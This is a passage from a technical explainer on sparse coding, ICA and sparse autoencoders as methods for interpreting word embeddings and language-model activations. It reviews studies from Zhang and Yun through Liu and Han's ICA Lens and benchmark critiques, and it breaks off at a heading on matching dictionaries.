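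Text embedding spaces in a single language can be aligned almost perfectly. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, aligned five embedding models in pairs, using different sentences for each model so that none could be paired directly. The method divides each space into 20 clusters and matches them so that the cosines between clusters in one space agree as closely as possible with those in the other. It repeats this 30 times, uses the matched clusters as landmarks to pair similar sentences, then fits a rotation between the spaces and refines it. For 8,192 test sentences, the closest vector in the other space was the correct one 96% to 100% of the time.

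So these spaces are similar enough to align without translations or shared sentences. But such methods don't need the axes to match one by one, or even to exist. Dar mentioned that ICA axes might have been used as landmarks in place of clusters, but did not try them. The 2023 paper lists matching without translations as future work and suggests comparing the distributions of values along the axes.

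Dar's way of matching clusters would not work for ICA axes as it stands. The axes are all perpendicular in whitened space, so the cosines between them are all zero and can't be used to tell the axes apart. The remaining dependence between components might be more useful. Oyama and colleagues found that [windows] depends on [cpu] in English, so the matching axes in Spanish should show a similar dependence.

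Matching of this kind can fail even when two languages share a lot of structure. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes small neural networks that learned addition over a set of 113 numbers in two artificial languages. The two languages used almost the same subspace, with an overlap of 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces. Removing the subspace estimated from one language left the network unable to add in the other. Yet the network represented the same number with different directions in the two languages. Reading an answer from one language with the output vocabulary of the other gave the correct number only 1.1% of the time, barely above chance.

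The reason is that addition doesn't determine which number is which. If the numbers wrap around at 113, like the hours on a clock, doubling all of them keeps every correct sum correct. Word meanings are much less symmetrical, because topics differ in size and in which other topics they resemble. But some groups of axes may be hard to tell apart. Among components for individual US states, like those of Musil and Mareček, a method without a dictionary could easily match Ohio with Texas.

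## How did sparse coding pass from word vectors to language model activations?

Researchers who had used sparse coding on static word vectors soon applied it to the contextual vectors of language models such as BERT. But sparse autoencoders for activations came mainly from separate work that began in 2022 with a theory of how neural networks store features.

### From word vectors to BERT

In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) learned 1,000 atoms for 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, using non-negative coefficients and an ℓ1 penalty. To name an atom, they usually read about 100 of its top words, far more than the four in an intrusion test. They found no meaning for just under 10% of the atoms. In the code for "apple", the largest shares were 0.22 for mobile devices, 0.16 for fruit, 0.11 for organisms and 0.09 for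 desserts. Atoms with smaller shares made up the remaining 0.42.

They also used the atoms to edit word vectors. Adding four times the "female" atom to "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", and adding four times the "vehicle" atom to "hospital" gave "ambulance". On analogies, accuracy with GloVe rose from 72.7% to 78.0% when they accepted only answers with a high enough coefficient on the relevant group of atoms. For example, "queen" had to score higher on the "female" atoms than the male words in that part of the test. Ordinary vector arithmetic doesn't use the male words for comparison in this way, so part of the gain may come from the extra information.

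Zhang and colleagues suggested applying sparse coding next to transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT. Two of them, Yubei Chen and Bruno Olshausen, did this with other researchers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any layer should be a sum of contributions from the layers below. Yun, Chen and colleagues therefore learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of a BERT model with 768-dimensional vectors.

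One atom shows how BERT separates the senses of "left". At the input, the atom is equally active for the verb, as in "he left the room", and for other uses, as in "left hand". By layer 4, it is much more active for the verb. A classifier using only this atom's coefficient could recognise the verb with an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model trained to label parts of speech. But the classifier only has to handle "left", while the BERT model labels every word. Yun and colleagues also picked an atom that was clearly about this word.

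Other atoms respond to patterns that no static word vector could represent. One is active for measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as inches converted to centimetres. None of the atom's top 200 examples fit this pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% do at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10.

Yun and colleagues checked another atom, labelled "consecutive adjectives", by rewriting one of its top examples. The atom's coefficient was 9.5 for the original list of enthusiastic adjectives, 8.2 for negative adjectives, 6.2 for neutral ones and 0 for an unrelated sentence. So the atom responds to lists of adjectives, but the label leaves out the effect of their emotional tone.

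### A new reason to expect hidden features

Arora and colleagues' explanation of why a word vector should be a sum relies on averaging over the word's contexts. It doesn't carry over to language model activations, because each activation comes from one occurrence of a word in one context.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that small networks trained on artificial data with sparse features learned to use superposition. Superposition causes interference between features, which a nonlinear function has to filter out.

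In the toy dictionary of cars, Italian, clothing and sport, the clothing atom has a dot product of 2/3 with the sport atom, so a unit that detects sport by dot product alone would also respond to clothing. Subtracting 2/3 and setting negative results to zero removes this false signal, while pure sport still gives 1/3. But if clothing and cars are both present with a coefficient of 1, the dot product with the sport atom is 4/3, and subtracting 2/3 leaves a false signal of 2/3. Such a filter is therefore reliable only when few features are active at once.

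If networks do this, sparse coding is a natural way to recover the features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried it at Conjecture, an AI safety company, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated vectors from twice as many random feature directions as dimensions, letting features be correlated and making some more common than others. They trained an autoencoder with an ℓ1 penalty to reconstruct the vectors. To their slight surprise, its atoms closely matched the true directions when the penalty was within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. The method still worked when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. Others soon repeated this result, as *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports.

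The results on a small language model were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different atoms, and none of the signs that had identified the right settings on artificial data was conclusive. Sharkey and colleagues mentioned weak evidence for more than 100,000 features in a model with 256 dimensions. Sharkey later suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough, and regretted giving a number because many readers took it too seriously.

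### The two objectives side by side

In 2023, two teams got the method to work on language models. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, supervised by Sharkey, applied it to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They mainly studied the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

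The table compares the k-SVD objective that Arora and colleagues used for word vectors with the objective that Cunningham and colleagues used. In both, the columns of the matrix D are the atoms, each of length one.

| | k-SVD on word vectors | Sparse autoencoder on activations |
|---|---|---|
| What x represents | A word | One occurrence of a token |
| Code of x | a, from a separate search for each word | z = ReLU(Wx + b) |
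| Minimise, summed over all x | ‖x − Da‖² | ‖x − Dz‖² + α(z₁ + … + zₘ) |
| Constraint on the code | At most k nonzero coefficients | No negative coefficients |
| What training adjusts | D and every word's code | D, W and b |

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Cunningham and colleagues also set W = Dᵀ, so the same direction detects and represents each feature. Bricken and colleagues let W and Dᵀ differ.

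Zhang's and Yun's methods share features with both columns. They have an ℓ1 penalty and non-negative coefficients, like the autoencoder, but they search for each vector's code separately, as k-SVD does.

The encoder is a shortcut for this search. A common search method starts with every coefficient at zero. It repeatedly takes a step that reduces the squared error, subtracts a constant from each coefficient and sets negative ones to zero. For an ℓ1 penalty with weight λ and a suitable step size, the first step gives

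z = ReLU(Dᵀx − λ/2)

This is Cunningham and colleagues' encoder with every entry of b equal to −λ/2. Lecture notes from Princeton University trace the link between such searches and neural networks to Gregor and LeCun in 2010.

Stopping after one step introduces errors. For example, the vector for "tie" in the first section was 0.8 clothing plus 0.6 sport. If λ is 0.2, the first step gives 1.1 clothing, 1.03 sport, 0.3 cars and 0.1 Italian, while a complete search gives 0.74 clothing, 0.54 sport and nothing else. Training the encoder can reduce such errors but, as with SPINE, it can't always remove them.

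Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning methods before settling on autoencoders, partly because autoencoders can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a thorough search for each code might be "too strong" and find features in the activations that the language model itself can't access. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, and a transformer layer certainly doesn't do that, whereas an autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as such a layer. The argument is reasonable, but a language model has many layers and could extract a feature in several steps. Some researchers have since gone back to searching for each code, as a later section describes.

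### More atoms and far more data

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 atoms, while the word vector studies used between 1,000 and 3,000. Most of the increase disappears when atoms are counted per dimension. The dictionary Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 atoms, or eight per dimension, compared with ten for Faruqui and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues used two per dimension in their comparison with ICA.

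The amount of data changed much more. The vocabulary limits the number of word vectors, but a language model produces a new activation for every token it processes. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations and found that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

Even this is small compared with what the uniqueness theorem of Aharon and colleagues requires. For 4,096 atoms, it requires about 25 million vectors if each vector uses two atoms, and 46 billion if each uses three.

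Large autoencoders also have the practical problem that some units stop responding to any input. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead units to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. In some of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries for the neurons of Pythia-70M, so many units were dead that the remaining atoms were no longer overcomplete.

### Changing the model to test a feature

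A word vector produces no output by itself, so researchers could only judge an atom by its top words or by its usefulness in some other task. An activation affects what a language model predicts next, so researchers can change a feature and check whether the predictions change as expected from its label.

Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They also ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". Then they went back to the first sentence and gave selected features their coefficients z̄ from the second:

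x′ = x + Σ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ

The sum covers only the selected features. If these features carry the name, the predictions should move towards those for the sentence about Vanessa. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, moving the predictions this way took fewer and smaller changes with the autoencoder's features than with principal components. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity seems to matter. The test did not include ICA.

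Bricken and colleagues ran similar tests on individual features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This proportion rises to 98% for strong activations and falls to 25% for the weakest. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also prompted the model with a list of numbers and held the feature at its highest observed value, which changed the continuation as they expected.

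These tests are stronger evidence than a list of top words, because training an autoencoder doesn't use the language model's predictions. But Bricken and colleagues picked these features partly because they were easy to test. The features also don't capture everything in an activation. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

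### How ICA and PCA compared

Cunningham and colleagues also compared their features with those from ICA, PCA, random directions and the model's own coordinates, using an automatic score that OpenAI had developed for neurons.

1. Run the model on 50,000 short pieces of text and find the 20 that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 five of these, with the feature's activation on each token, and ask for an explanation.
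3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the feature's activations on five other strongly activating texts and five random ones.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

A perfect explanation would score 1. The explanations of the first five features of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The one that scored 0.55 was about the letter W and words that begin with it, and the one that scored −0.11 was about actions by a subject or object.

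For each method and layer of Pythia-70M, they averaged the scores of 150 features and published the averages as a bar chart without numerical values. The autoencoder scored much higher than every alternative in the early layers. ICA, the best of the alternatives, was comparable to it at layer 4. In the last layer, layer 5, the autoencoder had almost no advantage.

The researchers fitted PCA on as much data as they used for the autoencoders. ICA was slower to converge, so they fitted it on only 2 gigabytes of activations, about 4 million vectors from the residual stream or 1 million from the neurons. In a comment on the forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, one of them explained that they had not found a version of ICA that ran on graphics cards. The commenter said the autoencoders had 10 to 50 times as much data, but doubted that more data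 would have helped ICA, because its limited number of components leaves no room for rare features.

A limit on the number of features doesn't fully explain the gap, though. The autoencoder's features were about as interpretable when its dictionary had fewer atoms than dimensions, so a feature can score well without an overcomplete dictionary.

Another possible explanation is the autoencoder's threshold. The entries of b are negative in practice, so a feature stays at zero unless its direction is strongly present, whereas an ICA component is rarely exactly zero. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by allowing only as many ICA or PCA directions to be active at once as the autoencoder has active features on average. The threshold explained at most a small part of the difference.

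The signs of the ICA components may matter too. Most components of word vectors have only one interpretable end, which may be the negative one. The paper doesn't mention correcting the signs before choosing each component's top texts. If some components had the wrong sign, GPT-4 had to explain texts from their meaningless ends.

The score can also mislead. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an earlier report from the same project, found no advantage for the autoencoder over the model's own coordinates in one layer of the residual stream. But the autoencoder did better when the strongly activating texts and the random ones were scored separately. For example, some coordinates stay high throughout a text full of numbers, so the explanation "numeric values" separates that text from random ones and gets a high combined score, even if it can't predict any differences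 within the text. On the neurons of another layer, neither ICA nor PCA did better than single neurons.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features get broadly similar interpretability scores whether the transformer is trained or has random weights. A high score therefore doesn't show that a language model has learned the feature.

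The 2023 comparison supports autoencoders over ICA in the early layers of one small model, but it doesn't establish how good ICA can be. The next section describes how researchers returned to that question in 2026.

### Are activations sparse sums at all?

Sparse coding returns a dictionary for any set of vectors, including random noise. Readable features suggest that activations are roughly sparse sums of dictionary vectors, but they don't test this directly. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tried to measure how well activations fit this description.

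Counting the nonzero coefficients worked badly, because it overestimated the true number of features on artificial data. Their preferred measure, the normalised loss, is

(squared error + λ · sum of the coefficients) / (λ · largest coefficient)

with the numerator and the largest coefficient each averaged over all vectors. Suppose that every vector is exactly the sum of five atoms, each with a coefficient of 2. The error is zero, the coefficients add up to 10 and the largest is 2, so the measure gives 5. Weak features count for less than one, and any error raises the result.

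On artificial sparse sums in 256 dimensions, the measure was close to the correct value up to about 20 and then levelled off. It also distinguished these data from three controls that are not sparse sums of features:

- a Gaussian distribution
- a distribution with random directions and heavy-tailed lengths
- vectors whose coordinates are all random signs.

Deng and colleagues then applied sparse coding to the input vectors of small BERT models, GPT-2 and two other families of language models. The vectors from every model had a much lower normalised loss than Gaussian data, and the dictionaries explained over 90% of their variance. In GPT-2, the three main atoms for "season" were about television shows, the seasons of the year and lengths of time.

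These input vectors are static, with one per token, so this part of the study is another test of word embeddings. To study activations that depend on context, the researchers tested four small BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia. All the layers looked sparse, especially the first and last.

This is evidence for sparse sums, but the controls are too easy to beat. All three have the same variance in every direction, while real embeddings vary much more along some directions than others. Gaussian data that lie almost entirely within 10 of 512 dimensions would also need few atoms, although they have no special directions within those 10. A better control would be Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix as the activations, which would show whether the low loss comes from sparse features or only from unequal variances.

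### What the new work took from word embeddings

The papers' references show two routes from sparse coding to language models:

| Work | Earlier work on word vectors it cites | Main starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | NNSE, Faruqui, SPINE, Arora | Sparse coding of word vectors |
| Yun and colleagues (2021) | Faruqui, Arora, Zhang | Sparse coding of word vectors |
| Sharkey and colleagues (2022) | None | *Toy Models of Superposition* |
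| Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | None | Sharkey and colleagues |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | Faruqui, Arora, SPINE, Zhang | *Toy Models of Superposition* |

Yun and colleagues took their central idea directly from work on word vectors. They state, citing Arora and Zhang, that word vectors are sparse sums of elementary meanings, and propose the same for vectors in context. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yun's paper as a similar approach, which links them at least indirectly to the work on word vectors.

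The theory of superposition is also connected to word vectors. *Notes from the original paper*, a reader's summary of *Toy Models of Superposition*, lists Arora and colleagues' paper on word senses first among its references to earlier work on superposition. Deng and colleagues credit Faruqui and Arora with developing the idea that text embeddings are sums of sparse features.

The autoencoder itself seems to be a rediscovery. SPINE had used one on word vectors in 2017, but Sharkey and colleagues don't cite it, and their surprise that such a simple method worked suggests they didn't know of it. They took sparse coding from research on images and signals, including a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field on photographs. Olshausen also worked on the papers by Zhang and Yun, so those papers and the work by Sharkey and colleagues both draw on his earlier research.

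Bricken and colleagues list SPINE among the earlier work, but they credit Sharkey's team with focusing on autoencoders for language models. Trenton Bricken had commented on that team's 2022 report and replicated its results on artificial data, so the two teams' successes in 2023 were not independent discoveries. Bricken's co-author Adly Templeton had written *Word Equations*, the 2020 paper that used words as atoms. This gives the Anthropic team a personal link to word embeddings that its list of earlier work doesn't mention.

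## What do the two methods find inside language models?

The 2023 comparison in which sparse autoencoders beat ICA relied on a standard ICA program. Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that such programs often fail on language model activations, and that earlier work therefore underestimated ICA. They built a more reliable version and applied it to three small models: GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they ran ICA on one million residual stream activations taken from random positions in a general text collection. They also ran it on the models' static input embeddings.

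Their main motive was to reduce computation. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each autoencoder and, in total, more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Getting FastICA to converge

The standard version of FastICA counts a run as successful only if every direction has stopped moving. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so a run fails if one direction keeps oscillating, even when the other 767 have settled. With one million activations, the standard version succeeded on only 2 of the model's 12 layers.

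Another problem is that a few tokens have far longer activations than the rest. These tokens remain outliers after whitening and can dominate the search. Liu and Han made three changes:

1. Divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening. This raised the number of successful layers from 2 to 8.
2. If some directions are still moving at the end, accept the layer as long as 95% have stopped, and mark the others as unstable. This raised the number to 10.
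3. If a layer still fails, halve the number of components and try again.

The first two changes also reduced total iterations by 21.5%. Because of the first change, ICA's components describe only the directions of the activations, not their lengths.

Convergence alone doesn't show that components are meaningful. With 1,000 activations per layer, the new version converged on 9 layers, almost as many as with a million. But whitened activations in 768 dimensions have an average squared length of 768, so ICA can get a very high kurtosis by aligning a component with a single token's activation. That token would contribute 768²/1,000 ≈ 590 to the kurtosis, compared with about 0.6 if there were a million activations.

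### Kurtosis and context

If readable directions respond strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest, their activations should have heavy tails. Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of these activations. In all three models, it was close to zero for random directions, higher for the atoms of public sparse autoencoders and highest for ICA directions.

ICA's lead is expected, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The result for autoencoders is more interesting, because their training doesn't directly reward kurtosis. It suggests that the two methods find some of the same structure.

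The gap between ICA and autoencoders may be exaggerated, though. For ICA, Liu and Han used the directions that detect a component, but for autoencoders they used the directions that rebuild the activation. When atoms overlap, the dot product with one atom includes interference from others, which makes the values more Gaussian. The encoder's directions are supposed to reduce this interference, so using them would have made the comparison fairer.

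Liu and Han also measured how much text each component depends on. For each token on which a component was strongest, they gave the model only that token, then added the preceding tokens one at a time, up to 11 tokens. They stopped when the component was again among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. In early layers, most components needed only one token. Later layers had more components that needed context, and those that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

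Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. High kurtosis is therefore a better sign of a feature tied to particular words than of one tied to the topic of a whole passage.

### Labels for 150 components

To find out how many components people can interpret, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model, leaving out the unstable ones. An annotator read each component's strongest examples, proposed a label and wrote new sentences to test it, revising the label if necessary. Most components got a label with high confidence:

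| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

One GPT-2 component is labeled "gaming language". It scored 21.5 on a sentence of advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game, but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about when to leave a dinner. Other labels include "cryptography, computer security" and "reference to one of two recently introduced alternatives". Most labels are more ordinary. The annotator classed 54 components as responding to particular words, 33 to short phrases and 11 to features of spelling, such as the letter B.

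A second person then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences. The tests fully supported 121 of them and partly supported the other six.

The tests with new sentences make these labels more trustworthy than labels based only on top examples. But the tests were not blind, because the second person saw the original labels and could suggest better wording. More importantly, Liu and Han annotated only ICA components, not random directions or autoencoder features, so we can't tell how much of the 85% success rate is due to ICA and how much to the annotator's patience.

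The full list of labels partly makes up for the missing control. Six of the eight unclear components had an excess kurtosis between −1.1 and 1.2, so they were nearly as Gaussian as random directions. All but two of the 127 components with high-confidence labels had a kurtosis of at least 3. The annotator evidently didn't find a convincing label for everything. But the annotation tool displayed the kurtosis, which could have influenced the annotator's confidence.

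### Two benchmark tests

Liu and Han also used two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The first, sparse probing, measures whether a few features contain enough information to recognise a concept. For example, it picks the k features whose average values differ most between world news and other news, then trains a simple classifier on only those features. Liu and Han counted the positive and negative sides of each ICA component as separate features.

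ICA was competitive with the public autoencoders in all three models and consistently better than PCA. As with word vectors, it probably beats PCA because it concentrates the information in fewer components. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also beat autoencoders with smaller dictionaries.

The second test, targeted probe perturbation, sets to zero the N features most associated with a class. It then measures how much more this harms a classifier for that class than classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the public autoencoders when N was small or moderate, but the autoencoders matched or beat it when N was large.

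Counting features in this way favours ICA. An autoencoder may divide a topic such as world news among dozens of narrow features. Most of these are zero for any given text, and removing a feature that is already zero has no effect. An ICA component is rarely exactly zero, so removing it nearly always changes the activation. It would be fairer to compare the methods after equally large changes to the activations. At N = 500, however, ICA is at a disadvantage, because 500 is about a third of the 1,536 component sides it can provide for GPT-2 but only 3% of a dictionary with 16,000 atoms.

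The perturbation test itself may also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the perturbation score with 50 features was 23% of its mean, compared with 0.3% for sparse probing with five features. Chanin also found that perturbation scores with 50 or more features fell during training, which would mean that training made the autoencoders worse.

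Chanin then made artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them. With ten features removed, the perturbation score was almost uncorrelated with how well the atoms matched the true features (rank correlation −0.03). For sparse probing with four features, the correlation was 0.65 to 0.76 on tasks involving features the autoencoder could be expected to learn. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the perturbation test.

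Liu and Han cite this warning and don't rely on the perturbation result alone. The sparse probing result is more credible, but being competitive with autoencoders may not mean much. A 2026 study that Chanin cites found that autoencoders with random features do about as well on sparse probing as trained ones.

### Do ICA and autoencoders find the same directions?

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the autoencoder atom with the highest absolute cosine in the same layer. Most of these cosines were moderate. The table shows the lowest, median and highest among the components they had labelled:

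| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The closest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15 to the ICA direction, so 0.44 is well above chance. But a cosine of 0.44 also means that the atom accounts for only 19% of the ICA direction's squared length.

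Two directions can behave more alike than you would expect from their cosine. The GPT-2 component for the word "after" has a cosine of only 0.44 with its nearest atom, yet that atom's feature was the strongest autoencoder feature on the component's top example. In all three models, the nearest feature was active on the top example for the components with the median and highest cosines, but inactive for the component with the lowest. This check used only one token for each of nine components.

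The two methods also differ in how much of a sentence their features span. In a sentence about depositing a check, the autoencoder features mostly peaked at one token or a short span, while several ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash".

Comparing the methods can expose bad labels. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for autoencoder features, labelled one Gemma feature "positive affirmations and encouragement". Its closest ICA component seemed to be about stories centred on women. When Liu and Han tested the feature, it scored 99.5 for a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, 77 for the same sentence about a man, and 41 for a sentence about a man who loves cars and football. Encouragement doesn't fully explain these scores, though changing the hobbies lowered the score more than changing the gender.

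Liu and Han recommend ICA for a first look at a layer because it takes little compute, but not as a replacement for autoencoders. ICA can return at most 768 components for a layer of GPT-2, too few to give each of the thousands of rarer features its own component. The published tests only cover models with up to about two billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger ones, though the project page for *ICA Lens* has a guide to running it on one layer of a model with 27 billion.

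### Four uses of "bank"

Liu and Han studied how a language model separates the senses of an ambiguous word. They wrote a short paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river, and listed the five strongest ICA components for each use in several layers.

At the input, all four uses of "bank" have the same components because the embedding doesn't depend on context. In GPT-2, these include "bank, mortgage", "a room or place" and "letter B". If the embedding is a sum of senses, we would also hope to find a component about rivers, but none of the three models has one among its top five components. This fits the earlier evidence that a less common sense can be hard to detect in a static vector, though a river component could still be present with a smaller value.

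Later layers separate the uses of "bank". For the woman who "stopped at the bank", GPT-2's components include "financial" and "investment", even before any mention of a check or cash. For the woman "sitting on the grassy bank", they include "water", "crouch, sit" and "area, field". GPT-2 has no single component for riverbanks and represents this meaning by combining several broader ones.

The last use, "then a bank of earth", still has the components "financial" and "investment". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so "of earth" comes too late to affect this "bank", and the text just before it describes the other kind, with "counters, accounts, and vaults". In Qwen, one of the five strongest components for this "bank" is labelled "homonym".

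The components reflect the surrounding text as well as the sense of the word. "Water" is among the top five components for the second financial "bank" in several of GPT-2's layers, probably because the preceding sentence describes a river. The example shows how ICA can trace a word through a model, but one specially written paragraph isn't enough to establish how often the components match the intended sense.

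In Qwen's input embeddings, "king" and "queen", the pair known from vector arithmetic, both have a strong "royal" component. "Queen" also has components for "woman, female" and "letter Q", while "king" has one for "letter K" but none for men among its top five. So the difference between the two vectors contains spelling as well as gender.

### Testing autoencoders on ambiguous words

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of sparse autoencoders in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They used the Word-in-Context dataset, which contains pairs of sentences that share a word and records whether the word means the same in both. In one pair, "space" means outer space in one sentence and a gap between someone's teeth in the other.

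They selected 1,112 sentence pairs in which the shared word is a single token for GPT-2. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each sentence, they found the autoencoder feature that activated most strongly on that word. If features separate meanings, the two sentences should have the same top feature when the word's meaning is the same, and different top features otherwise. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

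The autoencoders they trained on layer 4 of GPT-2 were right 60% of the time with eight atoms per dimension and 67% with 64. Doubling the dictionary again brought no further gain. They also tested three public autoencoders:

| Model | Same feature when the meaning is the same | Same feature when the meanings differ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
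| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

In Gemma, a word's strongest feature therefore gives almost no information about which meaning is intended. In GPT-2 it gives some, but most pairs with different meanings still share their strongest feature.

The test looks at only one feature per word, so this result doesn't show that the codes fail to separate meanings. In the "bank" example, the strongest ICA component at layer 6 of GPT-2 is "financial" for the first financial use but "follows 'a'" for the second. The test would count this as a failure, even though "financial" is the second-strongest component for the second use. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing whole codes. A classifier trained on the original activations would also help, because it would show how much information about the meaning was available to the autoencoder.

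Minegishi and colleagues' main conclusion is that improving an autoencoder's trade-off between error and sparsity doesn't necessarily produce features that separate meanings. Newer designs aim for a smaller error with fewer nonzero coefficients. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest coefficients, and JumpReLU sets all coefficients below a threshold to zero. But on layer 4, ordinary ReLU had an F1 score of 0.76, compared with at most 0.67 for JumpReLU and 0.66 for TopK.

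Always using the same feature would also give an F1 score of 0.67, so by this measure the newer designs did no better than ignoring the context. But none of these autoencoders was very sparse. The ReLU version had 531 nonzero coefficients on average for a 768-dimensional vector, and the TopK versions had 96 to 384. The conclusion may not hold for autoencoders that use only a few dozen nonzero coefficients.

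They also found that features distinguish different meanings more often from about the sixth layer onwards, and more often in the output of the attention mechanism, which brings in information from other tokens. Both findings are plausible, but this measure counts only pairs with different meanings, so an autoencoder that picked its features at random would score almost perfectly, as their own calculation shows.

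### Sentences and documents

Sparse autoencoders also work on embeddings of whole sentences and documents. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained them on embeddings of abstracts from 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine learning papers. Their dictionaries had 3,072 to 9,216 atoms, with 16 to 64 active for each abstract.

GPT-4o labelled each feature from its five strongest abstracts and some that didn't activate it. A smaller model then used the label to predict which of six other abstracts would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning, with higher scores for smaller dictionaries. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that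 these features scored better than features of language model activations. This may be because the subject of an abstract is easier to predict than a feature's response to a single token.

O'Neill and colleagues also found families of features, in which a broad feature occurs with each of several narrower ones, but the narrower ones rarely occur together. ICA would have to represent such a family differently, as with cars and racing in the earlier example.

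The features can also be used to change a search. O'Neill and colleagues strengthened one feature of a query and removed another, then asked a language model to identify the changes from the search results alone. When the changed queries had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the model's accuracy was about 20% higher than for equally similar queries that another language model had rewritten in words. They tested only features with very reliable labels.

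In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained an autoencoder on embeddings of 3.8 million sentences from Wikipedia. It explained 93% of the variance with only 32 of its 12,288 atoms active per sentence. Some features are very specific, such as one for the number 21. Another responds to "Ajax" whether the sentence is about the football club, a ship or the Greek hero.

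The "Ajax" feature shows that even a vector for a whole sentence does not always have a separate feature for each meaning of a word. This may not be an error, because a code could combine one feature for the name with another for football, ships or mythology, much as GPT-2 combines several components to represent a riverbank.

Other work adapts the features to search engines. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) and *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) both add a term to the training objective that helps the codes match queries with relevant documents. The second, on medical texts, found that the features remained interpretable on collections the autoencoder hadn't seen. *Latent Terms* (2026) treats the features as a vocabulary, so BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, can use them in place of words.

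## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features every time?

Like FastICA, a sparse autoencoder starts from random values, so separate runs may find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,072 atoms each, trained on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

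### Matching two dictionaries

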